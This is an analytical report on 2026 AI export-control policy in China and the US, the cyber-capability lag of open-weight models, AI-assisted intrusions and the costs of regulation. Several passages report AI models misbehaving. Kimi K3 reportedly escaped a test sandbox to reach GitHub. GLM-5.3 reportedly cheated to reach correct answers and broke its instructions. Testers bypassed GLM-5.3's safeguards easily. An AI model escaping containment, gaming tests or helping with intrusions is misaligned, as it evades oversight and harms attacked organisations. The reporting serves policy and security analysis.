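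**The developer sells access to a model on its own servers.** A customer in Brazil could use the model through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model. The ministry says this would fall outside the controls, even for a restricted model, because the customer never receives the technology. If the developer moved the weights to its own cloud in Singapore to serve customers faster, that would be an export, but it could qualify for an automatic licence. The ministry's answer mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could offer foreigners online access to a prohibited one.

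**A developer installs unpublished weights on a foreign company's servers.** A bank in Frankfurt might want its own copy of a model so that customer data never leaves the building. Installing that copy would be an export, and nothing in the ministry's answers gives it an automatic licence. The developer would have to apply and might be refused. Baidu would face this problem with ERNIE 5.0, which is above the size threshold and has unpublished weights. Small models that run on a customer's own device would be exempt.

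Some arrangements fall between these cases. Z.ai offers models through Amazon Web Services, for example. If a Chinese developer ran an unpublished model on servers it rented from Amazon, it might control the weights without owning the machines. The ministry mentions a company's "own cloud" only as an example of a lower-risk arrangement, so others might also qualify.

The Frankfurt bank could download Kimi K3 today without Beijing's permission, but it would have to wait for a licence to install ERNIE 5.0. The draft gives developers that want customers like this bank a reason to publish their weights. ChinaTalk sees a similar incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Shivam (2026) reports from India, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, that foreign businesses still face some uncertainty about future releases.

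### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The temporary registration system took effect on the day the ministry published the draft, and it will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports they had started but not finished. Each company must judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

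ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a system, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract. This may be meant to cover open releases, since a developer signs no contract with the people who download its weights.

On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registering an export is different from getting a licence for it, although ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) called the registration a "new approval". Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, and no rule in force required officials to approve the releases.

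The announcement shows that at least two companies got through the process within six days. The account that posted it has an interest in calming the industry, and we can't tell from it whether officials delayed or discouraged anyone else. DeepSeek's registration is a little surprising, because none of its models had more than 2 trillion parameters at the time. It may have registered because of the ranking test, or to be safe.

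### Did the draft change what companies released?

In November, a few weeks after the draft, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their models Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. These changes look like a response to the draft, and Ding and Anderson present them that way, but none of the companies is quoted as saying that the draft was the reason.

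The draft is a plausible explanation for the cyber changes. A developer that fears its model might count as a prohibited attack tool can reduce that risk by making the model worse at attacks. But Tencent and Moonshot had other reasons to do this, including Kimi K3's escape from its British test environment and CrowdStrike's report on attacks using DeepSeek's model. Z.ai's security review of GLM-5.3 in August also suggests that Chinese developers paid attention to the problem before the draft.

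Alibaba's decision is harder to attribute to the draft. Under the draft, an open release would have qualified for an automatic licence, while a closed model would have needed an ordinary licence before a foreign customer could install it. Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep the weights private, and had withheld its strongest models before. It may have expected the final rules to be stricter, or officials may have advised it privately, but neither is on the public record.

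The order of events is weak evidence because companies knew something was coming. Alibaba attended the meetings that Reuters reported in July, and in answers transcribed by IT之家, the ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. A company could therefore have reacted to the draft before October. It could also have announced in November a decision it had made months earlier for other reasons. An internal instruction, or a statement by one of the companies, would be much better evidence.

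It is also unclear how far Kimi K3.1 Pro's cyber ability fell. Ding and Anderson give no scores, and no independent comparison with Kimi K3 appears to be public. The British test was of the older model. Testers would have to give both models the same hacking tasks to measure the drop. If the weights were available, they would also have to retrain K3.1 Pro to see how easily the lost ability came back.

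### How close is the draft to the June order?

Both measures use export law to control AI models, but they have little else in common.

| Measure | US letter, 12 June 2026 | Chinese draft, 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported way round one model's safeguards | Training data, scale, ranking or sensitive use |
| Timing | After release | Before technology leaves China |
| Aim | Foreigners' access to two models with strong cyber abilities | Transfers of valuable or dangerous technology |
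| Legal basis | Export-control law, through a letter to one company | Foreign Trade Law, through a public catalogue |
| Compulsory | Yes, until 30 June | Registration is; the licences and bans are still proposals |

The US letter and the Chinese draft differ most in how they treat online access. The Commerce Department apparently meant its letter to cover remote access, whereas the Chinese ministry would restrict transfers of the weights but not access through an API. Under the Chinese rules, foreign customers could have kept using Fable 5.

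Unlike the letter, the draft also gives companies criteria they can read beforehand, a month to comment and a list of exceptions. Some of the criteria are vague, but a developer can at least count its model's parameters, whereas it cannot predict when a report about its safeguards will alarm the US government.

A closer American equivalent is the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which put export controls on the weights of certain closed models, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* describes. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but the same threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in the Chinese draft. The Chinese ministry says it consulted international practice, and it seems to have copied the threshold from the US rule.

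Both governments therefore accept that a frontier model can be a controlled export, but Washington withdrew its letter and its earlier rule, and Beijing has yet to adopt its draft. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) also finds a parallel in how the Chinese proposals separate an underlying capability, such as a model's weights, from the services companies build on it.

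The draft would leave the differences between US and Chinese domestic safety rules unchanged. It would not affect models that stay in China, and it would not require developers to test whether a model can hack a hospital. A company could pass the content tests, launch a chatbot in China and publish the weights under an automatic licence without anyone measuring what the model can do. The voluntary US review does examine cyber capability.

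### Which predictions does it support?

The draft best supports the prediction that Beijing would act to avoid losing a strategic asset. It would select models by size and ranking, which identifies valuable models whether or not they are harmful. ChinaTalk says the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly protect intellectual property. Beijing also decided to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, which announced in August that it was independent again. The draft's rule on foreign takeovers would make that decision standing policy by requiring an export licence for a similar sale, even if the company had moved abroad first.

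Concern about cyberattacks clearly influenced the draft too, since attack tools are among the few AI technologies it would prohibit outright. No known attack on China with a Chinese model preceded the draft, so officials seem to have acted on what they feared might happen. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks cyber activity in the Asia-Pacific region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as "strategic assets that warrant tighter export controls". If he is right, it is hard to tell how much officials want to prevent attacks and how much they want to keep a strategic advantage, because restricting exports of a model that is good at hacking could serve both aims.

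The evidence for the other predictions is weaker. The ministry says it wants AI to stay under human control, and the thresholds for agents may partly reflect that, but it cites no incident in which a model escaped its operators' control. The biomedical part of the draft would prohibit exports of certain methods for modifying pathogens, but none of the three technical tests for large models measures whether a model could help someone use such methods.

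The draft controls are also milder than their trigger seemed to warrant. The ministry would let foreigners use China's best models online and let developers publish them after reporting the release. A government determined to keep a strategic asset could confine those models to users in China, as the scholars proposed for the most sensitive ones. The final text could remove either exception, and the ministry could make publication much harder by ending the automatic licence for open releases.

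## Can one country contain a dangerous capability if the other publishes it?

A country that restricts its own closed models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but it can't contain the ability for long if developers elsewhere publish models that have it. While Fable 5 was switched off, nobody could use it to search a hospital's software for flaws. That protection would have lasted only until a comparable open-weight model appeared, because people can use a downloaded model without permission from Anthropic or the Commerce Department. China's draft export controls would do little to delay such a release, since developers could still publish weights under an automatic licence.

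The value of a restriction therefore depends on the capability lag, the time between when an ability appears in the leading closed models and when it appears in open-weight ones. It also depends on what defenders repair during that time and whether attackers need a frontier model at all.

### Four to seven months

The best-documented estimate of the lag in hacking ability comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had done about as well on the same tests. It measured the lag as the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open-weight model it matched.

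Some of the tests were narrow, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how it works. The 70 tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

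The institute also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability. The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind.

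The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the institute measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the lower end of the new estimate. CAISI compared the model's overall abilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in hacking.

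UK AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run bank. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives the ranges more weight and suggests that open-weight models can look strong but generalise less well than closed ones.

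GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps the institute had ever seen. The institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce those jumps, and this is the estimate's most important limit.

### How Kimi K3 did

The British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before its weights became public. In the results, which CAISI updated on 12 August, K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading US models.

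| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench flaws where the model gained full control | Not compared here | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model gets partial credit for progress towards an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. K3 made some progress but never reached the most serious result, being able to run any code on the target. On the simulated network, however, it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. According to the assessment, K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack.

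K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits and attack the network. The testers had to disable the safeguards on the closed US models to measure what those models could do. They call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

It is less clear how K3 behaves when nobody has told it to attack anything. Ding and Anderson reported that it had broken out of a test environment at the British institute, but the joint assessment describes no escape. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) attributes a similar incident to a test by Frontier Security, a US start-up. That report led to a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the test environment's setup was at fault. The two accounts may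 describe the same event. Either way, the reported escape is much weaker evidence against K3 than its measured scores and its failure to refuse.

### GLM-5.3 closes most of the gap

K3 had failed to build complete exploits by itself. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can do so, as Mythos Preview could, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so on this measure the lag was about four months, well within Tang Jie's prediction of a Chinese equivalent by the end of the year.

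Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But they cite CAISI's separate finding, published on 17 September, that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. By then CAISI, which members of Congress had accused of going quiet in August, was again publishing assessments of at least some Chinese models.

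Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a less alarming estimate. It uses an index of cyber tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If Barry is counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the frontier of January or February, before Mythos. Both results can be right, because the index combines many skills while ExploitBench measures only exploit writing. GLM-5.3 may be about as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits but worse at other parts of an attack.

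The frontier had also moved past Mythos Preview by August, so a model that caught up with Mythos Preview would still be behind. The US models in the joint assessment gained full control on nearly half of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 percent of its attempts in Anthropic's tests. The testers may have counted attempts differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China goes too far in saying that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. The ExploitBench results support this for writing exploits, but Barry's broader index still shows a lag of about six months. A safer claim is that a six-month lead was never guaranteed, since the lag varies by skill and model.

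GLM-5.3's safeguards were also weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular found the model could carry out multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke its instructions.

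When Commerce issued its order on 12 June, two of the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 had already passed. Even if the department had never lifted the order, it could have kept exploit-writing of that standard from foreigners for only about two more months. Any abilities that only the newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had could have stayed out of reach for longer.

### When does a restriction buy enough time?

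This hypothetical example uses invented repair times. A government restricts a closed model at month 0, the day its hacking ability becomes known. An open-weight model with the same ability appears at month 4 or month 7, the two ends of the British estimate. Hospitals and banks start repairing their systems at month 0 and need three or six months to finish.

| Open equivalent appears | Repairs take 3 months | Repairs take 6 months |
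|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | Finished 1 month early | Exposed for 2 months |
| Month 7 | Finished 4 months early | Finished 1 month early |

The restriction gives defenders enough time to finish repairs in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where repairs are slow and the open-weight model arrives quickly, defenders are exposed for two months. They would have been exposed for six if attackers had been able to use the closed model freely from month 0.

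Restricting the model protects hospitals much less if defenders lose access too. Suppose hospitals need the model to find their flaws, and the government cuts them off for the first two months. That delays repairs by two months, so fast hospitals finish at month 5 and slow ones at month 8. If the open-weight model appears at month 4, the fast hospitals are exposed for one month and the slow ones for four. If it appears at month 7, only the slow ones are exposed, for one month.

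Anthropic's Project Glasswing was closer to the first version of the example, because defenders kept their access. They used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But after a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to write a fix, and every hospital that uses the software has to install it.

Defenders who fix flaws late can't count on attackers being slow. Security researchers sometimes publish a proof of concept, code that shows how to exploit a flaw. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the attacks that CrowdStrike (2026) observed on such flaws came within 48 hours of the code's publication. A capable open-weight model could shorten the wait further by writing the code itself. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned public information about a recently disclosed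 Chrome flaw and another known flaw into a working exploit. This took eight hours and cost about $20.

The example also has all defenders finishing at the same time. A large bank might need three months, while a rural clinic with one IT technician might need two years. A restriction of four to seven months can protect the bank, but the clinic will need other help, such as software that updates itself.

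### Fourteen countries in eleven days

Attackers are already using AI to carry out intrusions, before a Mythos-class open-weight model is available. On 29 October CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, starting on 17 October. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* describes the group's use of ARTEX, a framework that lets AI agents carry out intrusions, which it ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and 19 US organisations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors and defence.

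CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of its targets. This figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to install malware or explore the network at nine organisations.

The model seems to have added mainly speed and breadth. A hacker working by hand typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, whereas ARTEX sometimes entered more than 1,500. The agents tried several routes into a target at once and switched when one failed. According to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, CrowdStrike thinks this probably lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than they could by hand.

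There is less evidence that the model gave the attackers new skills. Vapor Panda has been breaking into government and research organisations since 2021, and a human operator steered the agents with instructions in Chinese. Many of the thousands of commands an hour may have been useless. CrowdStrike's published figures don't include an estimate of how many organisations the same group could have breached in 11 days without the model, which would be the best measure of what the model added. Part of the gain may also come from ARTEX, which could presumably run on another model.

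Cost helps explain why attackers would choose DeepSeek. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents consumed about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. In the British institute's tests, 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus. At those rates, the intrusion would have cost about $17 with DeepSeek, $640 with GLM or $1,200 with Claude. The attackers may have used a different DeepSeek model, and their mix of tokens would have differed from that in the tests, but a gap this large would matter to anyone attacking 200 organisations.

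The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reports a similar pattern, in which state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began delegating routine work to AI (*China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, The Straits Times). TeamT5 attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its low cost and weak safeguards, though the firm could not always identify which model the hackers used. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese open-source tool to breach several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October.

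These cases show that restricting the strongest models does not stop a great deal of misuse. V4-Pro was far from the frontier on the British ranges, yet a model from the same company was good enough for an experienced group. It is also unclear how much open weights contributed to the Vapor Panda attacks. The group could have run DeepSeek's model on its own machines, where nobody could interfere, or used an online service whose operator could have noticed and blocked it. Neither The Vanguard USA nor National Law Review reports which it did. Closed models can be misused too. CyCraft, TeamT5's counterpart, found that a company selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT for help during an attack on a Western think tank.

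China's draft export controls would probably not have helped. If Vapor Panda's operators were working in China with a Chinese model, they exported no technology, even though their victims were abroad.

### Defenders use open weights too

There is a case for publishing capable models despite these attacks. UK AISI points out that some safety research, including some of its own, requires direct access to a model's weights. Published models also offer the privacy and independence that appeal to Chinese officials. A hospital, for example, could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its patient records system without sending details of that system to anyone. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that the model's cyber abilities can help defenders.

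Whether defenders or attackers gain more probably depends on what they do with the flaws they find. A company that uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in its software can fix it permanently, while an attacker has to find one that is still open. This favours well-staffed companies that maintain their own software, but does little for organisations running old software that its makers no longer fix.

The hardware needed for the largest models offers some protection, but less than it appears to. TeamT5's researchers had seen no attack that used Kimi K3, and The Straits Times reports that they consider it prohibitively expensive for hackers to run. But attackers can rent a published model from a hosting company by the token. The host can watch for abuse, so the cost of hardware may push less wealthy attackers towards services that could catch them. This protection doesn't apply to an intelligence service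 with its own data centre, or to smaller models that run on cheaper machines.

Sudden US cut-offs like the one in June give America's allies a stronger reason to want open-weight models, because their defenders lost their tools too. A Canadian hospital network that had built its security checks around a closed US model, for example, would have reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. In 2026 the most capable downloadable models were mostly Chinese. An order meant to keep a capability away from China could therefore increase the use of Chinese models in friendly countries, although no survey seems to have measured whether it has.

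### What can Washington do about Chinese models?

US companies already rely on Chinese open-weight models, often where customers don't see them. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Cursor, an AI coding tool, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose its origin. The committee compares this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing, although that equipment was easier to find because it was visible on masts.

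A ban on Chinese models would be the broadest option. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither adopted one nor added developers to the Entity List, Commerce's trade blacklist, for allegedly copying US models. Z.ai was already on that list and still published GLM-5.3.

A US ban on Chinese models could force American cloud companies to stop hosting them and would make lawful businesses give them up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says officials may worry about harming start-ups that depend on the models. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that both suggest using government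 purchasing rules and publishing findings about security risks.

A ban would do very little to protect against hackers. Vapor Panda would have ignored it, and a copy on a server in another country would be outside US jurisdiction. American defenders who obeyed the ban would lose a tool that their attackers kept. A ban makes more sense as a way to keep US companies from running a Chinese model that could have a hidden flaw or make them dependent on its developer.

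Limits on government use are narrower and easier to enforce, because agencies can search their own systems and delete banned models, though they could miss a renamed one inside a supplier's product. A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies, and the proposed CHINA FIREWALL Act would also limit government use. On 20 November, the two House committees recommended that the government prohibit Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Those recommendations are not law, and both committee chairmen are Republicans who will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January.

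Testing all models in the same way would address dangerous abilities directly. Officials would test whether a model can build exploits and how easily users can get around its safeguards, and would apply the same limits to US and Chinese models that failed. Once a Chinese model's weights are public, officials can test it without the developer's cooperation. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows that they can sometimes test a model earlier, if the developer sells online access before releasing the weights.

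But testing a model before its weights are public doesn't let Washington stop their publication. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. By then a failing grade could have kept the model off US cloud services and warned customers, but it could not have prevented downloads. Equal treatment would also require Washington to change its own system. Its review of US frontier models is voluntary and the results are secret, so there is no common test to apply to Chinese models.

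| Option | Whose behaviour it could change | What happens to downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | US companies, hosts and law-abiding users | Use in the United States becomes illegal; hidden and foreign copies still work |
| Limits on government use | Federal agencies, and contractors if the rule covers them | Agencies delete their copies; everyone else keeps theirs |
| Same safety tests for all models | US hosts and customers, and developers that want their business | Officials can test them and bar failing models from US services; private copies still work |

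All three options can reach some downloaded weights inside the United States, but none can reach a copy held by a foreign hacker. The tests would be the most useful for cybersecurity, because they would show defenders what attackers can now do and which repairs are now urgent. The results would have to come out quickly. In the example above, if a defender needs three months to finish repairs and learns about the danger only when the open-weight model appears, it is exposed for the full three months.

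## Does regulating first cost a country its lead?

The safety rules now in force or close to passing would probably reduce the US lead over China only slightly, and access to computing power affects that lead much more. But fear of losing the lead has restrained US regulation more than any other concern. President Trump gave it as his reason for cancelling the May draft of his order on frontier models, and Sheehan expects opponents to raise it against any attempt to strengthen the version Trump signed. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a rule that delayed American developers by half a year could eliminate most of the lead.

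The argument has four steps:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers do not face similar delays, so they catch up.
3. The lost time is enough to put a Chinese company in front.
4. Chinese developers take less care, so the world's most capable models become more dangerous.

Some evidence supports the last step, since Chinese developers rarely publish safety results and simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards. But the last step matters only if the first three hold, and those depend on how much the rules delay developers and raise their costs.

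### China caught up under heavier rules

Sheehan's main evidence against the argument is China's record. For four years the country has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations, with more than half a dozen binding national rules. When the generative AI rules took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Some companies waited months for approval. Yet by early 2025 DeepSeek's V3 was good enough to help cut the value of US technology shares by hundreds of billions of dollars.

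Sheehan's claim that China "largely caught up" is a little generous. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed the leading US ones by about eight months across cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution puts the gap at six to nine months. Sheehan also thinks US companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, with Mythos as the clearest sign.

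His evidence shows that a country can enforce demanding rules and still make fast progress. He attributes most of China's catching up to talent, capital and computing power, and doesn't claim that the rules helped. He also credits the way China regulates. Officials issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often, and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write.

The rules still led some companies to abandon generative AI, and nobody knows what those companies would have built. China was also following the United States, which is easier than leading because a follower can study the leader's published research and train on its models' answers. The United States would have no one to copy if its own rules slowed it down.

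The timing of the Chinese rules probably also limited their burden on developers. The rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer waiting for approval could keep training its next model. The US review under Order 14409 also comes just before release and should have a similarly limited effect on research. But it tests hacking ability, which takes far more specialist work than asking a model political questions. China's experience with content tests is therefore little guide to the burden of capability tests.

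### One or two percent of a training run

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of regulation in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an Astral Codex Ten post he wrote before OpenAI released GPT-6. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill, and mainly counted the cost of testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

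Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he put their yearly budgets at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed that a developer would spend $25 million, because large companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent in total. He allowed perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

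Alexander then compared this with America's advantage in computing power, which he put at ten to one. If safety rules used up 2 percent of the budget, a US developer that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one 9.8 times as large. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, losing 2 percent shortens it by three to six days.

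The estimate depends on several uncertain numbers. The training cost was a forecast, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too high, because $25 million is only 1 percent of a $2.5 billion training run. The 1 percent figure for all costs is less reliable because it comes from conversations with unnamed laboratory staff. The tenfold advantage may also overstate the lead, since CAISI measured a gap of about eight months, not one or two years. Each lost day would matter more with a smaller lead, but a few days out of eight months is still very little.

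A more serious limitation is that he priced rules that mostly require disclosure and testing. The American AI Security Act would let the NSA delay a release by up to 60 days, which could matter far more to a developer than the price of the tests. Rasser argues that a 30-day review would delay a release only slightly because most of it could run alongside the testing that laboratories already do. That is plausible if officials get the model early, but less so if they receive the finished version just before release or find a problem that forces the developer to retrain the model.

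Alexander thinks some other rules could do real damage. His example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which would require schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI for decisions to write yearly impact assessments. A rich developer can absorb a fixed cost, but a small firm facing one may decide not to use AI at all. Since he expects China to compete mainly by using AI in factories, schools and weapons, he considers rules on users more dangerous to the US position than rules on frontier developers.

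He also doubts that safety rules slow the United States relative to China at all. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and better protection would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them. Chips that report their location would expose smuggling. Modest rules now might also prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher ones. These benefits are hard to measure, but none seems far-fetched.

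### Did customers leave in June?

Companies can plan for predictable duties, but not for an unannounced shutdown. Rasser calls a scheduled review a "known, priceable cost", whereas the June order cut off customers who were already using the models and gave no date for restoring access. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the order, told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. Rasser also thinks a respected review could win customers. He cites FedRAMP, the US government's security approval for cloud services, which helped agencies adopt these services faster because one approval could serve many buyers.

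Many people expected the shutdown to send customers to China. Zhipu (also called Z.ai) launched GLM-5.2 the day after it, and its founder called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" while promoting his own model's openness. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the South China Morning Post that the rise in Zhipu's share price showed how quickly investors had recognized the opportunity (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). The shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026). But the release of a strong new flagship model could have lifted the shares even without the US restrictions. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, and customers may behave differently.

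The best available usage data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that programmers use to send requests to models from many companies. Global Times' *Chinese AI-powered large-language models gain traction among foreign firms* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30 percent of the tokens used by US companies there in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46 percent. The average over the previous year was 11 percent. The shift was therefore well under way four months before the order.

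The worldwide figures show the same thing. By 13 September, Chinese models had handled more traffic than US ones on OpenRouter for 20 weeks in a row, since around the start of May, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The run continued through the week to 22 November, when Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

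The shutdown may have sped up an existing trend. AI Central's *The Undercut* claims that US companies' use of Chinese models surged while Fable 5 was offline, and dates the 46 percent peak to June. But it gives no weekly figures for the shutdown, and GLM-5.2's release could have caused a jump at the same time. The newsletter also says Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order for a second time in July, when he had already signed that order on 2 June, so its other claims need confirmation.

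Companies that switched in June mostly said they did it to save money. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek V4 and expected to save millions of dollars. Coinbase's chief executive said Chinese models were one way he kept AI costs low. DoorDash gave simpler work to a Kimi model but kept Fable for "the hardest work", which doesn't suggest that it had lost confidence in Anthropic. Few companies could have come to rely on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models.

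OpenRouter's figures also understate US companies' commercial position. In July, Anthropic handled about 13 percent of the platform's tokens but received more than half of customer spending there, OhmyNews reported. Programmers using a marketplace can switch models very easily and may care more about price than a bank with a long contract does.

There is good evidence that cheap Chinese models are winning customers, but no good evidence yet that the shutdown caused much of that shift. The greater commercial damage may come later, if foreign governments and large companies avoid US models because Washington might switch them off.

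### Chips and copied answers

Computing power affects the gap much more than any safety rule Alexander considered. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing advanced chip sales to China could cut that tenfold advantage to about twofold. By the same conversion as before, this would shorten a one-to-two-year lead by roughly 8 to 17 months. Alexander finds it inconsistent that David Sacks opposed safety rules for the sake of the race with China while trying to loosen chip controls.

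Chinese developers also depend heavily on computing power, as their spending shows. Z.ai and MiniMax spent about 11 billion yuan over three years, nearly half of it on renting computing power, according to Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs*. The article draws on a Nikkei Asia report from before the two companies listed on the stock market. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips often rented them in data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East.

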